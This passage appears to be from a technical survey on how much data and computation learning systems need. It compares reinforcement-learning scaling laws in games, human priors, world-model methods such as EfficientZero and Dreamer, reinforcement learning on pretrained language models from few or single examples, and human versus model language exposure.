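In language modelling, the loss falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model and the amount of text. It follows a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. Game scores are less regular. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the program earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little additional skill.

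Hilton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring performance in units of computation. They define a policy's intrinsic performance as the least computation needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same average score. For example, every policy in that family that averages 15 points has the same intrinsic performance, however much computation was used to train it.

With this measure, results from StarPilot, two other simple games, the digit task and a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 all fitted the same equation:

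$$\frac{1}{I^{\,k}} = \left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^{u} + \left(\frac{b}{E}\right)^{v}$$

*I* is intrinsic performance, *N* is the number of weights in the model and *E* is the number of interactions. The other symbols are constants fitted to each game. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as it plays more. If either term is large, performance stays low, however small the other term is. The equation has the same form as a well-known one for language models.

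Training computation *C* is roughly proportional to *N* times *E*, so the equation also gives the best way to divide a budget between a larger model and more play:

$$N \propto C^{\,v/(u+v)}$$

The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the three simple games, between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digit task, and about 0.76 for Dota 2. Careful measurements for language models gave about 0.50, which means that a budget 100 times as large should be used to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Earlier measurements for language models, which used a method closer to Hilton and colleagues', gave 0.73.

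The multiplier in front of the power law varies far more than the exponent. To use computation efficiently, a Dota 2 model needs about 2,000 times as much training as a model of the same size on the digit task with a horizon of 1, even though the two exponents are nearly equal. Models that generate small images need only about 20 times as much training as language models. Hilton and colleagues think differences in horizon plausibly explain the spread. They trust this broad picture more than their exact exponents, because they did not do a separate, fully tuned training run for every compute budget.

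In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues published a more careful test in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival that generates new levels for each run. Their algorithm was A2C, a simple form of policy gradient that trains a value estimate alongside the policy. At each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes, ten times each, to find the best size, measured in computation per frame. The best size grew as the compute budget to the power 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 2.7 times as large and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames.

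Intrinsic performance can't predict how well a larger run will play, because it is defined by computation. Zheng and colleagues instead adapted Elo, the rating system used in chess. They tested every trained program on the same 1,024 levels and, for each pair of programs, counted each level as a match won by the program with the higher score. Each tenfold increase in computation added 241 Elo points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for the program trained with more computation to win about four matches in five.

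Zheng and colleagues fitted these trends to small runs and tested them on larger ones. At ten times the largest budget used for fitting, the predicted win rates were off by about six percentage points. At 100 times, they were too high by about 11 points in both games. Extrapolations of average scores were much less accurate. The largest Craftax run reached 54.0 per cent of the maximum score, against a previous best of 20.6, but it used 135 billion frames, while the earlier program used 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues were looking for the best use of computation, which here took many more interactions.

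One stage of training in Craftax departed from the smooth trend, and the best model size fell as the compute budget grew. The programs had first learned to fight enemies, then found that entering a dungeon earned more reward and stopped fighting. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so a smaller model did better because it could train on more frames with the same computation. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment, and they tested only one algorithm. Elo ratings also only rank programs against each other, so they don't measure whether any of them plays well in absolute terms.

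In both studies the exponents are similar to those of language modelling, but the multipliers differ greatly. The multiplier differs even between games in Zheng and colleagues' results. With the same compute budget, the best Craftax model was about 14 times smaller than the best StarPilot model and so saw about 14 times as many frames, though part of this difference may come from the different networks they used for the two games. If the pattern is general, learning from reward improves with scale at about the same rate as learning from text but needs far more experience at every model size. Using more compute would then not shrink the gap, but changing the task, for example by giving rewards sooner, could.

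The evidence for this is still limited. For StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues found exponents of 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the difficulty setting, while Zheng and colleagues found 0.44. Both groups also chose games in which an unskilled player earns some reward. A program facing the lock would show no improvement for most of a million attempts, whatever the size of its network.

### What people bring to a new game

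Hilton and colleagues also compared their programs with people. They used their equation to estimate how an infinitely large network would learn, so that model size would not limit the result. On StarPilot, slowed to three frames a second, a person averages about 20 points after a few episodes. The infinitely large network would need 18 million interactions to match that, roughly 10,000 times as many as the person. On Dota 2, they estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to match what the network learns from 5 billion interactions, which means the network needs 100 to 1,000 times as many interactions.

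They call the StarPilot comparison unfair because much of the difficulty for the program lies in learning to recognise basic visual features, which every human player could already do. Dota 2 may be a fairer test because the program received organised information about the game rather than images, although human players still had the advantage of their existing intuitions about the world.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a game by changing the game so that they could use less of it. They built a small platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then made versions with altered appearance or controls and asked 120 new people to play each version without instructions.

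| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Whole screen rotated, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Background textured so that platforms and ladders don't stand out | 4.7 |
| Objects given misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
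| Every platform and ladder also given a different look | 7.6 |
| Plain-block objects hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. These players still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves their character left.

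To check whether the harder versions were simply more confusing to look at, Dubey and colleagues made similar changes to a smaller game and trained a program on it that gets an extra reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict. The program needed about 4 million actions with or without the cues about what objects are and what they do. People had finished an early version of this small game in about 3,000 actions, and needed 6,500 when new textures hid its familiar cues. The program therefore went from needing about 1,300 times as many actions as people to about 600 times as many.

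One change did slow the program, which needed nearly twice as many actions when similar objects no longer looked alike. Its network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so it was built to treat things that look alike as the same. Designers therefore supply some knowledge even to a learner that starts "from scratch".

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and the game ended. A program pressing keys at random found hidden rewards along the way and earned nearly four times as much.

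These experiments show that prior knowledge accounts for a large part of the human advantage. They can't show how large, because nobody can remove all of an adult's knowledge and then measure how fast the person learns.

### World models and replay

Most of the programs described so far use each interaction once or a few times and then discard it. An agent can learn more from the same play by storing it and training on it repeatedly, which is called replay. It can also learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and then practise on play the model simulates.

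The standard test of these methods is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that 0 per cent matches random play and 100 per cent matches a person who has also had two hours to practise. The benchmark was introduced with SimPLe, a method that the survey *World Models* (2026) describes as alternating between collecting 6,400 real frames and practising on 16,000 imagined episodes. SimPLe's median score was 14 per cent.

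*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first method to beat the human level. Before each action, EfficientZero uses its world model to search through possible futures, and it trains its policy to choose the actions that the search rates best. It also repeats the search on stored play using its current model, because choices recorded early in training came from a much weaker player. EfficientZero reached a mean of 194 per cent of the human level and a median of 109 per cent. DQN, an older method, had reached similar scores, with a mean of 220 per cent and a median of 96 per cent, using 500 times as much play.

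The most important ingredient was the training signal for the world model. MuZero, the method that EfficientZero builds on, trained its model to predict only rewards, the total of future rewards and the actions that its search would favour. With two hours of play, these signals were too weak to produce a good model. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next situation with what happens, and each comparison covers hundreds of numbers. Without this comparison, the mean score fell from 194 to 88 per cent. Like next-token prediction, it gives the model a detailed correction at every step. The correction doesn't depend on the reward, so it isn't limited to one bit per episode.

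A successor, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), raised the mean to 243 per cent and the median to 129 per cent. A method called BBF also scored well without planning in a learned model. It relies on a larger network and heavy replay, and reached a mean of 225 per cent and a median of 92 per cent.

EfficientZero V2 failed completely at some of the games included in these averages. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points against 69,571 for a person, and in Freeway it scored zero. A world model learns from what the agent has experienced. If the agent has tried the lock a thousand times without success, every reward in the model's training data is zero, and the model has no basis for predicting which combination works.

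The Dreamer series trains its policy mainly on play simulated by a learned world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the third version, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which never plays the real game during training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its world model instead learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The policy first imitated those players, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the model.

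*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) made a similar trade on Atari. Kim built world models from 100,000 recorded actions per game and trained policies entirely inside them. In the real games, the median policy achieved 77 per cent of the improvement over random play that an expert program had reached with hundreds of millions of interactions. But the recordings came from the expert's own policy, so the expert had already done the exploration. Kim also found that a single model trained on all 26 games kept improving with size once it was large enough, while for some games, larger models trained on that game alone made worse predictions.

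Another system, *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), learned all 26 games with a single model and reached 110 per cent of the human level after 100,000 steps per game.

These savings require extra computation, and the amount varies widely. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) timed two methods on the same graphics processor with the same two hours of play per game. The third version of Dreamer took 4 to 4.5 hours, while DIAMOND, which predicts detailed images of the future, took 145 to 150 hours.

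### Whether imagined games count

AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games against itself to master chess and Go. Later work suggests that an agent could learn the rules from far fewer real games and simulate the rest internally. In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the millions of games would still be central to how the system learns, even if most were simulated.

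Byrnes accepts that replay and imagined play are useful to a developer with plenty of computation and little data, but considers them mostly irrelevant to comparisons between machines and people. He argues that someone replaying a chess game mentally is paying little attention to anything else, so the imagined game replaces real experience, and a person can't fit millions of such games into a lifetime. The post under discussion argued instead that the brain probably does learn from a world model, and that this, together with prior knowledge, explains much of why people need so little experience. Another participant suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes found implausible.

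Counting interactions and computation separately resolves part of the disagreement. An imagined game uses no real interactions, which matters a great deal if the real game involves a robot or a person. It does use computation, and the number of real samples doesn't indicate how much. Wang and colleagues compared EfficientZero V2 with TD-MPC2, another method that plans with a learned model, on a set of simulated robot-control tasks. With the same number of real interactions, the two reached similar average scores, 723 and 741. To choose each action, EfficientZero V2 predicted 32 imagined states and TD-MPC2 predicted 9,216. Over 100,000 real steps, that comes to about 3 million imagined states for EfficientZero V2 and more than 900 million for TD-MPC2.

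## Experiments on pretrained language models: when reinforcement learning needs little data

Reinforcement learning needed billions of frames to master some video games, yet it can raise a language model's maths score with a thousand problems, and in one experiment it did so with a single problem. The gap is partly due to the different units. A frame is one step of experience, whereas a problem is a prompt that the model may attempt hundreds or even millions of times. Another reason is that a game-playing program with random weights has to learn everything from the reward, while a pretrained model can often solve some of the problems before training begins.

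### Counting prompts and rollouts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 maths problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and training passes through the whole set ten times:

$$1{,}000 \times 16 \times 10 = 160{,}000 \text{ episodes}$$

If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes 1.6 billion tokens over 160,000 attempts. Each attempt gets one pass/fail score, so the run provides at most 160,000 bits of reward.

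People contributed only 1,000 problems and their answers, less than a tenth of the number of example answers used to train InstructGPT. But the model took 1.6 billion actions, if each token counts as one. That is about 90 times the 18 million interactions that Hilton and colleagues estimated a very large network would need to match a person at StarPilot.

Reinforcement learning needs little human data here only because a program scores the attempts. A person who spent one minute judging each of 160,000 attempts would need about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

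### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 billion weights, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, also gave 73.6 per cent.

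Training on a single problem reduced the number of distinct prompts but not the number of episodes. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight replies to each copy, or 1,024 attempts. The best average result came after 2,000 steps and about 2 million attempts, compared with 1.6 million for the run on 1,209 problems. Wang and colleagues also picked their best problems by first training on the full set and ranking the problems by how much their pass rates varied. The choice of problem usually made little difference, since most of those they tried raised the score by around 30 points. Exceptions included a problem with a wrong answer key, which raised it by 18 points, and one that was too hard, which raised it by 9.

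Another of the successful problems is to find the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got the early steps right, and in 58 per cent of its attempts it also gave the correct final answer, the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The answer key had a slightly wrong value, 12.8. It's hard to see what new mathematics the model could have learned from this problem.

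Much of the gain came from formatting answers correctly. The grading program looks for a final answer inside a box, and before training the model boxed its answer in only 60 per cent of its replies. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the program could read, right or wrong, the score rose to 65.0, a gain of 29 points out of the total 37.6. They also put the sail problem in a larger Qwen model's prompt as a worked example, without any training. Its score rose from 51.0 to 75.4, compared with 79.2 after reinforcement learning on the same problem.

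The rest of the gain is harder to explain. The model was already solving its one training problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average score on six maths benchmarks rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The reward provides no training signal once every reply passes, but the training objective also included a small bonus for varied output, and without it the model improved little after step 150. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the bonus led the model to try new ways of reasoning, while the reward kept those attempts correct. Eventually its replies to the training problem mixed the right calculation with multilingual gibberish, though its replies to the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

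Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that single-example training works only on tasks the base model already does fairly well. Training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on one maths problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8 to 65.2, close to the 71.0 from a full training set. On SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, the full set raised the same model's score from 1.5 to 42.6, while one puzzle left it at 0.8. The model had never solved that puzzle in its initial attempts, so it had no successes to learn from. When Wu and colleagues instead used puzzles that it had solved once or five times in 16 attempts, the model soon mastered them and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types.

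Some of Qwen's maths ability may come from having seen the tests. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH500 problem's text, the model completed the rest word for word 21 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that leaked tests can't be the whole explanation, because training on one puzzle also raised Qwen's score from 27.2 to 69.2 on a set of reasoning problems with no sign of leakage. Training with random rewards raised its MATH500 score from 40.8 to 57.5, though it lowered the score of a Llama model. Qwen's gain can't have come from information in the rewards, because they were random.

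Later work has tried to design a better single example. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) combined several subjects in one synthetic problem and reported larger gains across science and maths from that problem than from bigger datasets. Given Wu and colleagues' results, such an example probably works by prompting the model to use skills it already has.

### How little of the model has to change

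The experiment by Morris and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Training only 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised a model's GSM8K score by 15 points, about twice the gain from SFT on the same 13. Training a single parameter added about 4 points. On six maths benchmarks of varying difficulty combined, training 196 parameters achieved 87 per cent of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

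The GSM8K gain was smaller in a second set of experiments, where the same model scored 88.2 before training instead of 76, and training 13 numbers raised its score to 91.8. The change in test set-up added 12 points without any training, so much of the original 15-point gain may have come from learning how to present answers. Small updates were also less effective for a Qwen model specialised in maths, which got only 29 per cent of the full improvement from training 196 numbers and 70 per cent from training 392.

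### Demonstrations against rewards

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) compares the two kinds of training directly on a new set of tasks about diagnosing failed AI training runs. The model reads a faulty configuration and some log excerpts, then must name the fault and correct the settings. A program generates the tasks and gives partial credit, with a maximum score of 1.

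The 3-billion-weight base model scored 0.311 on the harder tasks. One pass through 1,200 demonstrations raised that to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning from the base model left it at 0.314. In the main experiment, the model scored 0.828 after two passes through the demonstrations and 0.830 after 60 further steps of reinforcement learning. On the task types chosen in advance for the comparison, reinforcement learning added 0.22 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51, so the true gain could be zero. On unfamiliar variants of the tasks it added 0.33 points, with an interval just above zero.

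This comparison matches the tasks but not the amount of experience. Sixty steps with 16 prompts and eight replies per prompt come to 7,680 episodes, about a twentieth of the number in the worked count above, and cover at most 960 of the 1,200 tasks, once each. The demonstrations were also perfect, because the program that generated the tasks supplied the answers. The result shows that demonstrations can teach an unfamiliar task with far fewer samples, but not what reinforcement learning would have achieved with a million episodes.

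Sagtani and Garg suggest that reinforcement learning added so little after SFT because the model repeated the same mistake on every attempt at a task, which provided little signal for further training. On 95 of the 160 harder tasks that the model still didn't solve perfectly, all three test attempts earned the same score.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found the opposite ranking on maths. Their base model, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, scored 71.6 on MATH500. SFT on 5,000 worked solutions lowered the score to 65.8, while reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems raised it to 79.8. On the harder AIME problems, the two methods did about equally well. Sagtani and Garg's demonstrations contained exactly the answers that the test required, whereas Yin and colleagues' came from a separate collection of maths solutions. Imitating those solutions meant learning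 their style as well as their mathematics, which may be why SFT lowered the MATH500 score.

SFT can also damage other abilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on maths, using both SFT and reinforcement learning. The SFT solutions came from a larger Qwen model, and training on them made Gemma worse in every area outside maths that they tested. Reinforcement learning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In their mathematical model of training, SFT reinforces only the strategy used in each demonstration, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces every strategy that succeeds and preserves the base model's preferences among them.

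Yin and colleagues' study mainly tested how training on one kind of task affects performance on another, varying the prompts and the reward separately. Training on chat prompts, with a reward model as the judge, raised the MATH500 score to 79.2, almost as high as the score after training on maths problems with checked answers. Maths training helped conversation much less. On AlpacaEval, where a judging model compares replies with those of a reference system, the adjusted win rate rose from 4.3 per cent to 29.9 per cent after maths training and to 61.2 per cent after chat training.

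The number of prompts also mattered more for conversation. With about 1,000 chat prompts, the model had already made most of its eventual gain on MATH500, scoring 76.4, and its programming score had reached its maximum. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. But the run on 5,000 prompts had four times as many training steps as the run on 1,000, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training. The prompt count also excludes the large collection of human preferences used to train the reward model.

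| Reinforcement learning run | Different prompts | Episodes | Test | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one problem | 1 | about 2 million | MATH500 | 36.0 → 73.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, larger set | 1,209 | about 1.6 million | MATH500 | 36.0 → 73.6 |
| Morris and colleagues, 13 numbers | 7,500 | 90,000 | GSM8K | 76 → 91 |
| Yin and colleagues, chat prompts | about 1,000 | 15,360 | MATH500 | 71.6 → 76.4 |
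| Yin and colleagues, chat prompts | 5,000 | 61,440 | MATH500 | 71.6 → 79.2 |
| Sagtani and Garg, from the base model | at most 960 | 7,680 | Fault diagnosis | 30.9 → 32.5 |

### What the base model's coverage determines

The puzzle that Wu and colleagues' model never solved illustrates a limit that *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) made precise. In the paper's simplified setting, a learner receives prompts, draws replies from a model and chooses which ones to send for scoring. Foster and colleagues count draws and scores separately. A draw uses computation, while a score may require a person or a slow checking program.

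Coverage is how much probability the base model already gives to good replies. Foster and colleagues measure it with a coefficient that gets larger as coverage gets worse:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π* is the ideal policy, which balances high reward against a penalty for drifting away from the base model. If the ideal policy almost always gives one particular reply, and the base model gives that reply once in a million attempts, *C* is about a million. Foster and colleagues proved that any training algorithm in this setting then needs on the order of a million draws, and the computation to produce them, as long as the penalty is weak enough to allow such a large change.

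The number of scores doesn't have to grow with *C*. In their setting, a reply's reward depends on *d* features, so a score for one reply also gives information about others with similar features. The number of scores needed to get within ε of the ideal can be as low as roughly

$$\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

whatever the coverage. A learner can achieve this by exploring actively: it generates many replies and asks for scores only on the ones that would tell it most. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm that keeps the number of scores small in this way, while its computation grows no faster than a fixed power of *C* and the other quantities.

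Common training methods explore passively. They sample replies from the current policy, score them all and rely on some being good, so they need more scores as well as more computation when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues also proved that changing the training objective to encourage exploration can't fix this efficiently if the learner still just samples from the resulting policy. The learner has to do extra work to choose among the replies. Under further assumptions, exploring one token at a time reduces the problem, because the model needs reasonable coverage only of each next token instead of the whole reply.

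These proofs cover models in which all layers but the last are frozen, so they don't give exact requirements for training a full network. But the difference between draws and scores matters a great deal for an assistant that learns from people. It may be worth generating thousands of replies to find the few that a person should judge.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If a base model could already solve a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning may only have made it more reliable. Researchers usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem with pass rate *p*, the chance of at least one success is

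$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another once in 100 attempts. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5 to 45 per cent, but the expected share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues made this crossover central to the debate, and newer experiments have found it too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's score by 2.1 points when it had one attempt, but lowered it from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent when it had 64. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at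 each.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the improvement to individual tokens. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's pass rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They had the original model write each solution, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 per cent of the gain alone. With the substitutions, the original model solved 67.5 per cent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model.

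A few tokens can change a lot, however, because all the later text depends on them. The solutions with substitutions were nearly twice as long as the untrained model's own. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the untrained model's most probable token at the same positions, with the same opening, the pass rate reached only 14.7 per cent, against 18.4 with the trained model's choices. So training had taught the model which tokens to choose at those positions, even if the untrained model could write most of what followed.

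Other results are harder to explain as greater reliability alone. Cheng and colleagues found the usual crossover on most maths tests, but not on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. There, reinforcement learning on maths raised the pass rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the score with 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chess, where an engine can check every move. They trained small models on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also reinforced wrong moves.

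Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, review similar claims for long training runs, including ProRL, which reported solutions its base model could not reach by sampling. They also warn that many comparisons give the trained model more attempts than the base model, and that some gains shrink or disappear under equal conditions. Trained models also decline fewer questions, which can raise their scores without making them more accurate on the questions they would have answered anyway.

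A solution may not be new even if it never appears in the base model's samples. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7 per cent of the trained model's replies used a strategy missing from 16 base-model replies to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 44 per cent of such sets of 16. Sampling more replies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If training raises the frequency of a successful strategy from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 100, the chance of seeing it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10 per cent to nearly 100. The model would seem to have gained a new ability, although training had only made an existing strategy more common.

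A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so asking whether it could have produced a solution at all isn't very useful. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that two other properties of the base model matter: whether it finds complete solutions within a practical number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when asked for that step alone. If it finds complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more likely. If it can carry out each step but almost never produces a complete solution, the difficulty is in combining the steps. If it can't carry out one of the steps, it has to learn that step first.

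Some measurements suggest how rare initial successes can be for reinforcement learning to still work. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), models trained on a few example solutions before reinforcement learning on physics problems. Reinforcement learning succeeded in all 22 cases where those examples had raised the pass rate to at least 2 per cent. Below 0.5 per cent, the pass rate no longer predicted whether it would succeed. In one case without examples, preliminary training on the model's own verified solutions to other problems raised the pass rate from zero to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent, and reinforcement learning then succeeded. In the sequence-writing task from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, pass/fail rewards failed, but partial credit raised the success rate from about 0.5 per cent to nearly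 50 per cent.

On familiar maths, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities the model already has, which explains why so few prompts can be enough. Where successes are rare, reinforcement learning can still teach a model to do things it could not do in practice before, but it needs many more attempts or a better starting point.

### Returns to more training

Small prompt sets can start an improvement, but that doesn't mean further improvement is cheap. Khatri and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as the computation spent on reinforcement learning increases, eventually levelling off at a ceiling. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to approach it. They therefore fitted a straight line to the earlier part of the curve:

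$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *C* is computation, not coverage, *R* is the score, and the values marked "ref" are a reference point on the line. Every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount, *B*, to the score. If the first tenfold increase adds five points, the next five points require another tenfold increase.

The starting model affects both the height and the slope of the line. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess, models with a lower next-token loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The slope, *B*, also grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so models with more pretraining gained more from each unit of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a billion weights, pretrained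 on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of maths text.

When a chess model with 20 million weights was scored on a single attempt, the best share of total computation for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. With 16 attempts, the larger models gained little from reinforcement learning, and further pretraining was often the better use of computation.

Extrapolating these curves to new conditions is risky. Cheng and colleagues derived both the S-shaped curve and the straight line from a model in which training gradually shifts probability between strategies. They then fitted the curves to the early part of several runs and tried to predict the rest. How well this worked depended on the training data and the test, so a developer can't assume that a curve fitted to maths scores will predict progress in another domain.

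## How much data language modelling itself needs, and how to reduce it

A thousand maths problems can be enough for reinforcement learning because the model has already learned from trillions of tokens of text. People learn a language, and much else, from far less text than any assistant does, even though next-token prediction looks efficient compared with learning from a single score.

### People and models compared

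The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words over 18 years, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. Patel puts the training data of the most advanced models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much text as a person does by age 18, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much.

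The human figure may be too high. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate that children are exposed to between 2 and 7 million words a year, which comes to 36 to 126 million by the age of 18. But nobody knows as much law, medicine and programming as a leading assistant, so some of the model's extra text goes toward learning a wider range of subjects.

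Evolution might account for part of the gap, since it shaped the brain long before the child heard a word. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome has no room for the connection strengths of a trained brain. Patel thinks evolution instead found the equivalent of good training settings and loss functions. That could still be an enormous advantage, because instructions for learning can be short. A few hundred lines of code determine how a language model learns. But the advantage would then be a better way of learning, which is what Patel says the models lack.

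Another objection is that the count leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Patel estimates that this adds up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is still at most a tenth of 10 trillion. The estimate depends heavily on how one converts vision into tokens. From measurements of guinea-pig retinas, Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 18 years of waking life, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than ten times the information in 100 trillion tokens at Ord's rate of 3 bits each. Most of those bits are redundant, because one view of a room is nearly the same as the next, and nobody knows how many of them a child learns from.

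People who are blind or deaf provide better evidence than either estimate. They lack much of the usual sensory data, yet their general intelligence is the same as everyone else's. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but cites no measurements. A child in a signing family may get plenty of language. So people can do without sight or without hearing, but it doesn't follow that they could do without any experience of the physical world, since a blind child still moves around, handles objects and talks to people.

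People also bring a lifetime of experience to a new task, as Dubey and colleagues found with their altered platform game. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but has already spent 16 years among moving objects and other people. Patel counts those 16 years and still concludes that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Part of that difference may come from network size. A self-driving car's network has to be small enough to run on a computer inside the car, and smaller networks need more data.

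Pretrained models aren't blank slates either, and Patel considers this the stronger reply. If trillions of tokens only made up for evolution and childhood, later skills should take little teaching. Instead, by Patel's account, each skill takes hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model may attempt every practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. But this argument leaves out what models learn from their prompts. An assistant can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once. It loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless further training puts it into the weights.

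### Whether a larger model would close the gap

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so a model the size of a brain might learn as efficiently as one. A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, named after their model Chinchilla, allows a rough check:

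$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and *A* and *B* are fitted constants.

Training takes computation roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. The best way to divide a fixed budget is the point where a small shift from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which happens when

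$$0.34\,\frac{A}{N^{0.34}} = 0.28\,\frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

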